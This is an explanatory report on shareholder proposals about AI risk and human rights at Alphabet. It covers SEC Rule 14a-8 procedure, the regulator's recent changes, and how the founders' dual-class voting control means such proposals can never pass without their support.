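# Shareholder proposals on AI risk at Alphabet and the limits of dual-class voting

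## What is a shareholder proposal, and how does one reach Alphabet's ballot?

Alphabet, the parent company of Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, held its annual meeting on 5 June 2026. Shareholders voted on ten proposals written by other shareholders. Four had AI in their titles. The board opposed all ten, and none passed.

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor writes and the company puts to a vote at its annual meeting. Most ask for a report, a policy or a change in how the board works. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 gives investors the right to have a proposal printed and sent out at the company's expense. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, first adopted the rule in 1942. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that a public company must include a proposal in its proxy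 materials if the sponsor meets certain eligibility and procedural requirements and none of the listed grounds for exclusion applies. The main item in those materials is the proxy statement, which sets out everything up for a vote and the board's recommendations. Most shareholders vote in advance and never attend the meeting, so a proposal reaches very few voters unless it appears in the proxy statement, which reaches practically all of them.

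### Filing

One of the four AI proposals asked Alphabet to give its audit committee formal oversight of AI, including its risks to human rights. The lead filer was the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, acting through the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), a Canadian responsible-investment organisation.

An investor needs little stock to file a proposal. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* set the current thresholds in 2020: at least $2,000 of the company's shares held for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. Investors may not pool their shares to meet a threshold, and the filer must keep the shares until the meeting. The shares must also carry a vote on the proposal, so an investor who owns only Alphabet's non-voting Class C stock cannot file. No one may submit more than one proposal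 for the same meeting, and filers must offer times to discuss their proposals with the company. The proposal and its supporting statement may total no more than 500 words.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that the filers of 2026 were a mixed group. Besides the church pension plan, they included another religious investor, Mercy Investment Services, which manages money for the Catholic Sisters of Mercy and co-filed a proposal for equal voting rights. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-linked pension funds, wanted a report on immigration policy. Trillium, Zevin, NorthStar and Vancity are responsible-investment managers, which weigh social and environmental questions when choosing and overseeing their holdings. Zevin filed on behalf of Denise and Gerald Bergman. Filers on the political right included the National Legal and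 Policy Center, an advocacy group, and Inspire Investing, which runs funds on conservative Christian principles.

The four AI proposals split evenly across that divide. SHARE filed a proposal on board oversight, and Vancity filed one on AI-generated misinformation. The National Legal and Policy Center asked about the data Alphabet uses to train its models, and Inspire asked about the water AI consumes. Inspire distances itself from environmental campaigners in its proposal and asks for a report free of "non-fiduciary metrics". Interest in AI appears to cross political lines, though the filers plainly want different things.

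### Exclusion

Once a proposal arrives, the company either includes it in its proxy statement or tries to exclude it. *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*, a guide by the law firm Carpenter Wellington, lists thirteen grounds for exclusion. For example, a company can seek to exclude a proposal that pursues a personal grievance, duplicates another proposal, or asks for something the company has already mostly done.

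The ground for exclusion that matters most for AI proposals is "management functions", which lawyers usually call ordinary business. It reflects the view that shareholders should not vote on how a company runs from day to day. A proposal can avoid exclusion if it concerns a policy question large enough to go beyond daily management. Even then, the company may object that the filer is micromanaging by prescribing methods, details or timetables that managers should decide. AI proposals are close to the line between daily management and broader policy. Choosing data to train a model is routine work for engineers, but whether a company takes other people's data improperly is a matter of public controversy. This probably explains some of the cautious drafting. None of the four AI proposals calls for Alphabet to change or withdraw a product, and Vancity's lets the board and management choose which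 further remedies the report covers.

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an informal assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The filer could write to the staff to object. The staff's view was not binding, but in practice the staff settled these disputes.

On 17 November the SEC (2025) announced that its Division of Corporation Finance would stop answering most of these requests for the season ending on 30 September 2026, citing the backlog after a long government shutdown and the amount of existing guidance. A company excluding a proposal still had to notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before publishing its proxy statement, which for Alphabet's 2026 meeting meant early February. If the company wanted a letter, it had only to declare without qualification that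 it had a reasonable basis for exclusion. The staff would then reply that they did not object, without evaluating that basis.

The staff were still willing to consider one question, whether state law allows non-binding proposals at all, but no company asked them about it during the season. On 14 August 2026, the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) ended both that review and the letters of no objection. Companies must still file their notices, but the SEC will not respond to them.

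Investors opposed the change from the start. In January, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large public pension funds, asked the regulator to reverse it (*Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Other investors sued over excluded proposals. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* counts five such lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. In one, since settled, New York City's employee pension fund sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity data as ordinary business.

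Despite fears of a wave of exclusions, companies filed over 100 fewer exclusion notices than the season before, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. But shareholders also filed about 20 per cent fewer proposals, and the exclusions disproportionately affected new and revised ones, so the lower total is only partly reassuring.

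Alphabet hardly used its new freedom to exclude proposals. It filed one exclusion notice in 2025 and one in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which is a firm that recommends to institutional investors how to vote. Amazon filed twelve notices in 2025 and seven in 2026. Four of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude in 2025, when SEC staff were reviewing requests, still reached the ballot, but none of the seven did in 2026. AI proposals at Alphabet have mostly reached the ballot and lost there, so exclusion explains very little about their fate. Alphabet may file few notices because its founders hold most of the votes, which leaves its board with little to fear from a ballot. Meta, which its founder also controls, sought no exclusions in 2026, but three companies are too few to confirm this explanation.

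### The vote

Alphabet issued its proxy statement on 24 April 2026, six weeks before the meeting. It contains each proposal in the filer's words, followed by the board's opposing statement, which is not subject to the 500-word limit. SHARE's case takes up about a page, and the board's reply takes up more than a page and a half.

The board repeatedly replies that Alphabet's existing disclosures cover the subject and that a further report would be "duplicative". It also argued against the immigration proposal on the grounds that workforce planning is part of ordinary business operations. Companies can use that argument to seek to exclude a proposal from the ballot, but Alphabet included this one and used the argument to ask shareholders to vote against it.

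Filers can respond before the meeting with an exempt solicitation, a public letter that argues for a particular vote. It is exempt from the heavier rules on collecting other investors' proxies because its writer doesn't collect any. According to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, large shareholders who urge others to vote a certain way must file a notice with the SEC. Anyone can then read the letter in the SEC's public database.

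Somebody has to present the proposal at the meeting. If the filer does not appear, Alphabet need not hold the vote. Otherwise the holders of Class A shares, with one vote each, and Class B shares, with ten, vote together as a single body. To pass, a proposal needs votes in favour from a majority of the voting power that is present, in person or by proxy, and entitled to vote on it. With F for the votes in favour, A for those against and N for abstentions, the condition is

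F / (F + A + N) > 1/2.

An abstention thus has the same effect as a vote against. Support, the figure people usually quote, leaves out abstentions and equals F / (F + A). A proposal can therefore fail with more than 50 per cent support. If 48 per cent of the voting power present favours a proposal, 42 per cent opposes it and 10 per cent abstains, it fails with 53.3 per cent support.

If a shareholder signs a proxy card without marking a choice, Alphabet votes those shares as the board recommends. In 2026 the board recommended voting against every shareholder proposal. If someone who holds shares through a broker gives no voting instructions, the broker may not vote them on a shareholder proposal, and they are left out of the calculation. None of these rules has decided the outcome of an AI proposal. The founders alone held 52.9 per cent of the votes at the 2026 meeting, according to Glass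 Lewis.

Alphabet announces preliminary results at the meeting. It then has four business days to report the final results on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for events that investors should hear about before the next regular report. SHARE's proposal received 3.7 per cent of the vote.

Even a majority vote would not have bound the board. Alphabet is a Delaware company, and Delaware law gives directors the power to manage a company. A proposal that ordered them to act might be improper under state law, which is one of the thirteen grounds for exclusion. Filers therefore make requests, and the operative sentence of each of the four AI proposals begins with "Shareholders request" or similar words. Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that companies can still feel pressure to take such votes seriously. Some of that pressure comes from the next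 election of directors, when investors can vote against a board that ignores them. This threat is weaker than usual at Alphabet because the founders' shares also count in that election.

A low vote, by contrast, can have a definite legal effect. A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if shareholders have voted on that subject within the past five calendar years, the latest vote fell within the past three, and support in that latest vote was

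- below 5 per cent, where there has been one vote in the five years;
- below 15 per cent, where there have been two;
- below 25 per cent, where there have been three or more.

The SEC raised these resubmission thresholds from 3, 6 and 10 per cent with effect from January 2021. Because the thresholds rise with each vote, a subject that draws a steady 12 per cent every year is safe after its first vote but can be excluded after its second. A company may still include a proposal that has missed its threshold. SHARE's result fell below even the lowest threshold.

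### The plan to abolish the rule

Investors may soon lose this procedure, because on 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The SEC now holds that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and may have discouraged states from writing their own laws.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, also objects to who uses the rule. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* reports his complaint that one individual was responsible for about 41 per cent of the proposals voted on in the 2025–2026 season, and that only 8 per cent of that person's proposals won a majority. Atkins called this the "tyranny of the minority". The complaint fits Alphabet's four AI proposals badly, since a different organisation filed each one.

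The rule's cost is also disputed. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reports that the SEC expects rescission to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, Alphabet's ten proposals in 2026 cost it about half a million dollars. McRitchie, an investor advocate who is campaigning against the change, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. SOC Investment Group, which filed the immigration proposal at Alphabet, also strongly opposes rescission.

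State law offers no ready substitute, because no US state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, as the Pulitzer Center points out. Alphabet's bylaws let a shareholder bring business to the meeting without including it in the proxy statement, if the shareholder gives written notice between 5 February and 7 March for the 2027 meeting. But the shareholder would have to reach the other voters without the company's help. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would also give management more authority to vote the proxies it holds on proposals left out of the company's materials, unless the shareholders who gave those proxies opt out. McRitchie describes the opt-out as a box to tick, so leaving it blank would count as consent. A companion SEC proposal would abolish the notices of exempt solicitation.

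Alphabet's investors would lose the guarantee that a proposal meeting the rule's conditions goes into the company's proxy materials, and so reaches the other voters at the company's expense. Their proposals already have no chance of passing while the founders vote against them.

Public comments closed on 20 November 2026. At the start of December the SEC had not taken its final vote, and the ownership tiers and resubmission thresholds still applied, but it could vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Alphabet's deadline for proposals to its 2027 meeting is 25 December 2026. McRitchie wants Congress to press for a transition that keeps proposals already submitted under the current rule.

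## How do the founders keep control, and what is said for and against it?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin own about an eighth of Alphabet's shares but cast more than half of its votes, because the company has three classes of shares. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten, and a Class C share carries none. All three receive the same dividend.

### From two classes to three

At its 2004 IPO, Google sold Class A shares to the public, while the founders and other early insiders kept Class B shares. Page and Brin told the new shareholders that they wanted a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons", and Alphabet's board still quotes that phrase to defend the structure.

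Class B shares never reach the market because almost any sale or gift automatically converts them into Class A shares, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), issued for a share sale in June. The exceptions mainly cover estate planning and transfers between Page and Brin. Holders may also convert their shares at any time. A founder who sells a Class B share therefore gives up ten votes, and the buyer gets one. When another insider sells Class B shares, the founders' share of the vote rises because the total number of votes falls while theirs stays the same. If every Class B holder except Page and Brin converted, the founders' share would rise from 52.7 to about 55.9 per cent.

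Google paid its staff partly in shares and could buy companies with them, but under the original arrangement every new Class A share diluted the founders' votes. In an April 2012 letter to shareholders, Page and Brin gave that dilution as their reason for proposing a non-voting class. Google then distributed one non-voting Class C share for each Class A or Class B share outstanding on 27 March 2014. This didn't change anyone's voting power, but it let the company issue new shares without adding votes.

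Some shareholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in late 2013, before the distribution. The settlement led to agreements meant to stop the founders from selling much of their economic stake while keeping all their votes. Page and Brin must each own at least as many Class C shares as Class B. If a founder with 100 of each, and so 1,000 votes, drops to 90 Class C shares, ten of his Class B shares convert to Class A, which leaves him with 910 votes. The restriction generally ends once the two founders together hold less than 34 per cent of the votes. Waiving or amending it sooner requires a recommendation from a committee of independent directors who own no Class B shares, and approval from every director except Page and Brin.

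Alphabet now grants its staff only Class C shares. At the 2026 meeting, shareholders added 200 million of them to the employee stock plan. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of filings data, puts the plan's total at 1.016 billion shares, counting awards not yet paid out and shares still available for new ones. Because these are Class C shares, the founders keep 52.7 per cent of the vote. If all of them were Class A shares, that figure would eventually fall to 49.2 per cent and the founders would lose their majority.

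### The count on 6 April 2026

Only people who held shares on the record date, 6 April 2026, could vote at the June meeting. Shares carried the following votes on that date.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5,823,665,113 | 1 | 5,823,665,113 | 41.1% |
| B | 835,779,041 | 10 | 8,357,790,410 | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456,336,540 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
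| Total | 12,115,780,694 | | 14,181,455,523 | 100% |

Page held 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3. Their total of 52.7 per cent is slightly below the 52.9 that Glass Lewis reports. Suppose every Class A share backed a proposal and every Class B share opposed it. Support would be

5,823,665,113 / 14,181,455,523 = 41.1%,

and the proposal would fail. It would also fail if all the other Class B holders changed sides and left Page and Brin alone in opposition, because support would then reach only 47.3 per cent.

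The practical ceiling is lower still, since some Class A holders do not vote. On most items at the 2026 meeting, shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes, counting abstentions. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes went against a proposal, the remaining 4.01 billion could give it at most 32.4 per cent. Any result at Alphabet should be judged against that figure. A proposal that gets 31 per cent has probably won nearly all the Class A votes cast, even though it appears to have lost heavily.

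Neither founder alone has a majority of the votes, so their control depends on their agreeing with each other. If Brin joined the Class A holders in backing a proposal, Page could not stop it. No such split is publicly known.

The founders' control has no end date, but it will probably not outlast them. When a Class B holder dies, the shares convert to Class A, although a founder may leave his voting control to the other for up to nine months. After that, on the April 2026 figures, Brin would hold about 33.6 per cent of the votes if he survived Page, and Page would hold about 35.5 per cent if he survived Brin. Either would still be by far the largest voter, but other shareholders could outvote him. Both men are 53, so this may be decades away.

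Investors seem to put little value on a Class A vote. On 2 June 2026 a Class A share closed at $361.85 and a Class C share at $358.39, a difference of about 1 per cent. Other things can affect that gap, such as how easily each class trades, but one would expect a vote that cannot change the result to add little to the share price.

### The share sale of June 2026

New Class A shares dilute the founders, so a large enough sale could end their majority. On 2 June 2026, three days before the annual meeting, Alphabet (2026) announced that it was raising $84.75 billion to expand its AI infrastructure and computing power. The total had four parts:

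- $18 billion from a public offering of 25,459,689 Class A shares and the same number of Class C shares.
- $16.75 billion of preferred stock in two series. After about three years, one series must convert into Class A shares and the other into Class C.
- $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment conglomerate, for 14,212,035 Class A shares and 14,359,656 Class C shares.
- Up to $40 billion of Class A and Class C shares that Alphabet may sell gradually on the open market.

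The last item was an upper limit, and Alphabet had not yet raised any of it. Most of it was not meant for data centres, since Alphabet expected to spend about $30 billion of the proceeds on taxes that fall due when employees receive their shares. The total later grew. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), includes extra preferred stock that the underwriters had an option to buy.

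None of these sales created Class B shares. Alphabet told buyers that the new Class A shares would not materially affect the founders' relative voting power, and the effect has been small. The public offering reduced Class B's share of the votes from 58.93 to 58.83 per cent. With Berkshire's shares included, Page and Brin still held about 52.6 per cent. If Alphabet sold the whole $40 billion as Class A shares at the June offering price, and the first series of preferred stock converted at that price too, the founders would have about 52.1 per cent. Alphabet would have to issue some 778 million new Class A shares, worth more than $275 billion at the June price, to bring them below half.

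The sale could not have affected the votes on the AI proposals either. Berkshire and the buyers in the public offering received their shares on 4 June, one day before the meeting but two months after the record date for voting. Berkshire paid about $5 billion for its Class A shares, which carry roughly 0.1 per cent of the votes.

### Why an advisory majority matters elsewhere

Most obviously, the founders can outvote everyone else. Advisory votes have force at other companies because investors can vote out directors who ignore a majority, and the founders' voting power also weakens that threat at Alphabet.

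All of Alphabet's directors stand for election every year, and each nominee needs a majority of the voting power present to win. A nominee who falls short must offer to resign, and the board's governance committee considers the offer. In 2026 the founders' 7.48 billion votes made up about 60 per cent of those cast on each nominee, abstentions included. That is enough to elect anyone they support, and no director has lost a seat because of protest votes.

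Cumulative voting would let outside shareholders elect some directors, because they could put all their votes on a few candidates. In an election for ten seats, a group needs just over one eleventh of the votes to be sure of one seat, and just over four elevenths, or 36.4 per cent, to be sure of four. Class A holders had 41.1 per cent of the votes in April 2026, so they could have elected four directors if they had all voted together. Alphabet's certificate of incorporation prohibits cumulative voting, so Class A holders are not guaranteed any seats.

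The board replies that it holds management to account. Seven of its ten members are independent, and so is its chair. Independence here mostly concerns a director's ties to the company and its management. The founders still have enough votes to remove an independent director, with or without cause.

Research on other companies gives some idea of what outside shareholders lose when founders control the vote. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) studied corporate governance proposals that won a majority between 1997 and 2004. Boards did not adopt most of them, though the adoption rate nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40 per cent. Boards responded to pressure, such as the size of the vote and the influence of the filer, but the usual measures of good governance did not predict adoption. Outside directors who adopted such proposals were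 about a fifth less likely to lose their seats. This is a correlation, and directors who listen to shareholders may be safer for other reasons.

Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012) provide stronger evidence of cause and effect in *The Vote Is Cast*. They compared governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, reasoning that the result of a very close vote is nearly random. They found that share prices rose when proposals passed, and estimated that adopting one proposal adds 2.8 per cent to a company's value. Investors evidently expect a bare majority to have consequences even when the vote is advisory. No proposal at Alphabet can win a majority if the founders oppose it. Both studies concern governance rules, however, and a majority for a report on AI might influence a board less.

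### The proposal for equal votes

Some investors have challenged the share structure itself. Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal for equal voting rights at every annual meeting from 2023 to 2026. NorthStar's pension plan was the lead filer in 2026.

The proposal asks the board to take "all practicable steps in its control" towards one vote per share for all outstanding stock. It recommends phasing out unequal voting within seven years, or another period the board can justify. The 2024 version set the same period, according to *Equal shareholder voting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a record kept by PRI, a network of responsible investors.

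If every Alphabet share had one vote, including Class C shares, which now have none, Page and Brin would go from a majority of the votes to roughly an eighth. Between them they own 748 million Class A and Class B shares, nearly all of them Class B, and the settlement requires them to own at least as many Class C shares as Class B. Their combined holdings are therefore at least 12.3 per cent of all shares.

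The filers argue that Alphabet takes the public's money but refuses shareholders an equal voice. They point out that the founders no longer run the company but still control it, and that employees with Class C shares have no vote on the executives they work for. They also cite the Council of Institutional Investors, which recommends phasing out dual-class voting within seven years, a limit Google passed in 2011.

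Support barely changed between 2023 and 2026. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 3.94 billion votes for and 8.87 billion against, or 30.8 per cent support. Support was 31.3 per cent in 2024, based on the counts in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), about 30.7 per cent in 2025 and about 31.2 per cent in 2026. These results are just below the ceiling of about 32 per cent, and the filers estimate that 98 per cent of outside votes backed the proposal in 2025.

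The board could not introduce equal voting alone, even if it wanted to. It would probably have to amend the certificate of incorporation in a way that harms Class B holders, and Delaware law could require a separate vote of that class on such a change. Page and Brin own 89.4 per cent of Class B shares, so a class vote would give them a second veto. This may be why the filers ask only for steps within the board's control. Page and Brin could give up their extra votes at any time by converting their shares, without anyone's permission.

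The board defends the share structure mainly by arguing that it insulates Alphabet from short-term pressure and lets management take calculated risks on large projects, such as the company's "pioneering work in AI". The board also says that its governance committee, made up entirely of independent directors, regularly reviews the structure's risks.

Some of this is plausible. Other Bets, the group that includes the self-driving car company Waymo, lost $7.5 billion in 2025, and a board more exposed to impatient investors might have cut it back. AI is a weaker example because Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which give shareholders one vote per share, have also invested enormous sums in it. Alphabet's success shows that a company can prosper under founder control, but not how Alphabet would have done without it. The board also cites its majority standard for electing directors as a form of accountability,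 although the founders' votes alone are enough to meet that standard.

### What studies of dual-class companies find

Researchers have tried to measure whether dual-class structures help or harm investors. This is difficult because companies choose their own structure. A founder with an unusually promising business may be able to insist on extra votes, so in a simple comparison, the effect of a better business can look like an effect of the shares.

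Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of US dual-class companies for *Extreme Governance*. Because these companies separate votes from ownership, the effects of each can be estimated separately. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more votes or a wider gap between their votes and their ownership. When the study used outside predictors of dual-class status to account for companies choosing their own share structure, the estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

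*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, by Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), suggests how the harm might arise. The wider the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership, the more chief executives were paid and the more often they made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it. The gap is wide at Alphabet, where the founders hold more than 50 per cent of the votes with about an eighth of the shares.

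Some evidence also supports the board. Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016), in *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure*, found that dual-class companies faced less short-term pressure than similar single-class companies, and that the structure tended to raise the value of fast-growing companies. These findings are close to the board's argument, at least for a company's years of rapid growth.

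Company age may explain why these findings differ. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compares dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from the time they went public. The dual-class companies started with higher valuations on average, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. A founder's vision may be worth most when a company is young, while being unable to replace the founder may do more harm as the company ages.

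That pattern is the main argument for a time limit. Robert Jackson, then a member of the SEC, presented related evidence in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. His staff examined 157 dual-class IPOs over 15 years, some with an expiry date for the extra votes and some without one. Seven or more years after the IPO, the companies without one traded at a substantial discount to the others. The sample was small, and founders who accept a time limit may differ from those who refuse one.

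Alphabet has been public for 22 years, well past the age at which the average benefit of dual-class shares disappears. But Alphabet is unusually successful, so it could be an exception. These studies also measure value to shareholders, while the AI proposals are partly about harm to everyone else, which can happen even when the share price is high.

### Founder control and AI safety

A controlling founder could make a company safer. Suppose Google DeepMind found a serious danger in a new model, and delaying its release would cost billions in revenue. Directors at an ordinary company might fear being voted out by shareholders. Page and Brin could accept the loss and keep their board in place. They could also block a takeover by a less careful buyer.

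But the same votes would protect them if they decided to release the model anyway. Alphabet's share structure gives them power but no duty to put safety first. They also have a reason to care about profit, since their combined stake was worth more than $500 billion at June 2026 prices. Whether their control helps or harms therefore depends heavily on what the two men want.

The best evidence that the founders will sacrifice profit for a principle dates from 2010 and does not concern AI. That year Google stopped censoring its search results in China and moved the service to Hong Kong, giving up much of its business in a huge market. Brin, who spent his early childhood in the Soviet Union, was widely reported to have pushed for the decision. He has at least acknowledged the risks of AI. In a 2018 letter to shareholders, he discussed safety, fairness and the effect on jobs, and called for responsibility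 and care.

His later statements point the other way. In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported on a memo from Brin to employees working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He wrote that the "final race" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks, was under way. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the sweet spot for productivity. According to *The Verge*, he also complained that Google's products had too many filters and told staff to stop building "nanny products". Such filters can be clumsy or pointless, so the complaint does not necessarily show indifference to severe risks. Still, a controlling shareholder was asking for more speed and fewer restrictions, and staff would have had good reason to take him seriously.

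Page has said much less in public. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument between Page and Elon Musk. He writes that Page regarded digital life as a natural and desirable next step in evolution, worried that excessive fear of AI would delay its benefits, and accused Musk of favouring humans merely because of their species. This account gives little reason to expect Page to use his votes to slow AI down, but it is one witness's memory of a conversation at a party about a decade ago, and Page may have changed his mind since.

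Outsiders can't easily tell how closely either founder supervises AI safety. The board says that both "continue to deeply oversee the company's strategy" as directors. Its executive committee, made up of Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not meet in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The three may well confer informally. Neither founder is publicly known to have held back an AI model on safety grounds. On this limited evidence, founder control looks more likely to speed up Alphabet's AI work than to restrain it.

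Equal voting would not necessarily make the company more careful. Control would pass to outside shareholders, chiefly large investment managers, who might press harder for quick returns on Alphabet's AI spending. The company expects to make capital investments of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026. Those shareholders have also shown little interest in AI oversight so far. With all Class B votes removed, support for the 2026 proposal to give the audit committee formal oversight of AI was an estimated 11.5 per cent, so it would have failed under equal voting too.

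## What have investors asked about AI and human rights?

Between 2023 and 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted seven times on proposals about how the company's advertising, algorithms and cloud services affect people's rights. The board opposed all seven. The highest support was 18.6 per cent, well below the practical ceiling of about 32 per cent.

| Year | Subject of the proposal | Support |
|---|---|---:|
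| 2023 | Targeted advertising | 18.0% |
| 2023 | Algorithm disclosure | 17.0% |
| 2023 | Data centres in countries with poor rights records | 13.1% |
| 2024 | Targeted advertising | 18.6% |
| 2025 | Targeted advertising | 14.3% |
| 2025 | Customers in conflict-affected areas | 4.5% |
| 2026 | Customer data and government use of cloud and AI | 6.0% |

### Targeted advertising

Before SHARE turned to board oversight in 2026, it focused on Alphabet's advertising for three years. Acting for the same church pension plan, it asked the company to publish an independent human rights impact assessment of its AI-driven targeted ads. Advertising brought in more than $264 billion in 2024, over three quarters of Alphabet's revenue.

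When someone opens a page or video with space for an ad, advertisers compete for that space in an automated auction. Each advertiser has already described the audience it wants, such as people in one city who are shopping for a car. Google's models predict how likely the user is to respond to each ad, and the prediction helps decide which ad wins. The models can use the user's searches, viewing history and location. They can also use third-party cookies, which are small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser across unrelated websites.

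The filers warn that cookies can track people who never knowingly agreed to it, and that a profile built from that data can point to an illness or a debt that the person has told nobody about. They also warn of discrimination, which can happen even when no advertiser intends it, because a model trained on past clicks will tend to repeat any prejudice that shaped those clicks. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that searches for names given mostly to black children were more likely to bring up ads hinting at an arrest record. She could not tell whether the advertisers' choices or users' clicks were responsible. Her study predates most of today's ad technology, but Google still uses predicted responses to choose ads.

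SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) cites two newer press reports about targeted marketing at Google. In February 2025, *Wired* reported that a Google marketing platform let companies target devices using lists of people believed to have chronic illnesses or money troubles, although Google's published policies appear to ban such categories. In August 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that Google had broken its own rules by working on a campaign aimed at YouTube users aged 13 to 17, who were reached through a group of users whose age Google listed as "unknown". Google opened an internal investigation, and the campaign ended.

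The filers' claim that third-party cookies drive Google's ad infrastructure is weaker, because a search ad depends mostly on what the user has just typed. Search and related services brought in 56 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Ads on other companies' sites, where these cookies matter most, brought in 7 per cent.

The proposal left the method to the assessor. Alphabet has endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. An assessment that followed them would identify whose rights the ads could harm and how severe and likely each harm is, consult the people affected, and recommend remedies. The company would then report what it had done. In 2019 Google published a summary of an outside assessment of a much smaller product, a tool for recognising celebrities' faces. The version of the proposal published by the Investor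 Alliance for Human Rights (2023) argued that an ad system affecting billions of people deserved at least as much scrutiny.

SHARE's first proposal, filed in 2022, was narrower. It concerned Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), Google's planned replacement for third-party cookies. Under FLoC, the Chrome browser would have grouped people with similar browsing histories and told websites which group a visitor belonged to. Google abandoned the plan in favour of Topics, which instead shared a few of a user's broad interests, and SHARE withdrew its proposal. The investors met the company three times about it. Privacy groups and rival browser makers had also criticised FLoC, so the investors were at most partly responsible for the change.

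The meetings stopped once SHARE broadened its request to targeted advertising as a whole, and Alphabet refused to meet the filers in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024, more than 30 institutional investors managing over $1.5 trillion wrote to Alphabet to ask for the assessment. Alphabet replied that it was "unable to accommodate your request for engagement at this time". Four months later, Alphabet told shareholders in its *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025) that it proactively engages with them on human rights and responsible AI. The company may well do so with larger shareholders.

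The board's 2025 opposing statement relies on a central Human Rights Program, which advises product teams, carries out due diligence and consults outside experts. It also cites Google's rule that advertisers of jobs, housing and credit in the United States and Canada may not target or exclude people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or zip code. The statement adds that Google bars personalisation based on sensitive categories and publishes an annual Ads Safety Report on its efforts to stop misuse of its ad platforms.

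These protections mostly govern what an advertiser may choose. The filers also want to know what happens once Google's own models decide who sees the ad. An employer could follow every rule and still have a job ad shown mainly to men because the models predicted that men would click on it. Neither the targeting rules nor a count of bad ads would reveal that. The Human Rights Program may have studied the problem, in which case Alphabet could largely satisfy the filers by publishing a summary.

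The board's reply doesn't mention what may be its best evidence, the risk assessments Google publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires very large platforms to assess their risks to fundamental rights, including risks from how they select and present ads, and to have outside auditors check their compliance. The assessments cover much of what investors asked about, although Google writes them itself and they concern the EU.

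In April, the board also pointed to its work on privacy-enhancing technologies. Six months later, Google retired Topics and most of the project it belonged to but kept third-party cookies in Chrome, which weakened the board's answer on tracking.

The proposal let Alphabet leave anything relevant to litigation out of the assessment. The US Justice Department and a group of states were suing Google over its advertising business at the time, so lawyers could have used that exception to remove much of the assessment.

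Alphabet counted 2.28 billion votes for the proposal in 2023 and 10.38 billion against. SHARE estimates that 47.3 per cent of Class A votes backed it that year and 48.1 per cent in 2024. The group of filers then grew from three to eleven, and AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund, sent its chief investment officer to present the proposal at the 2025 meeting. Schelde (2025), in *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*, called the proposed assessment a first step in the due diligence that the UN principles require. Support nevertheless fell to 14.3 per cent, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices*.

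That result also missed the 25 per cent threshold for a third vote, so Alphabet could have excluded the proposal if it were filed a fourth time. This may be one reason SHARE filed a proposal on board oversight in 2026 instead. Another is that Alphabet had just removed human rights from its committee charters.

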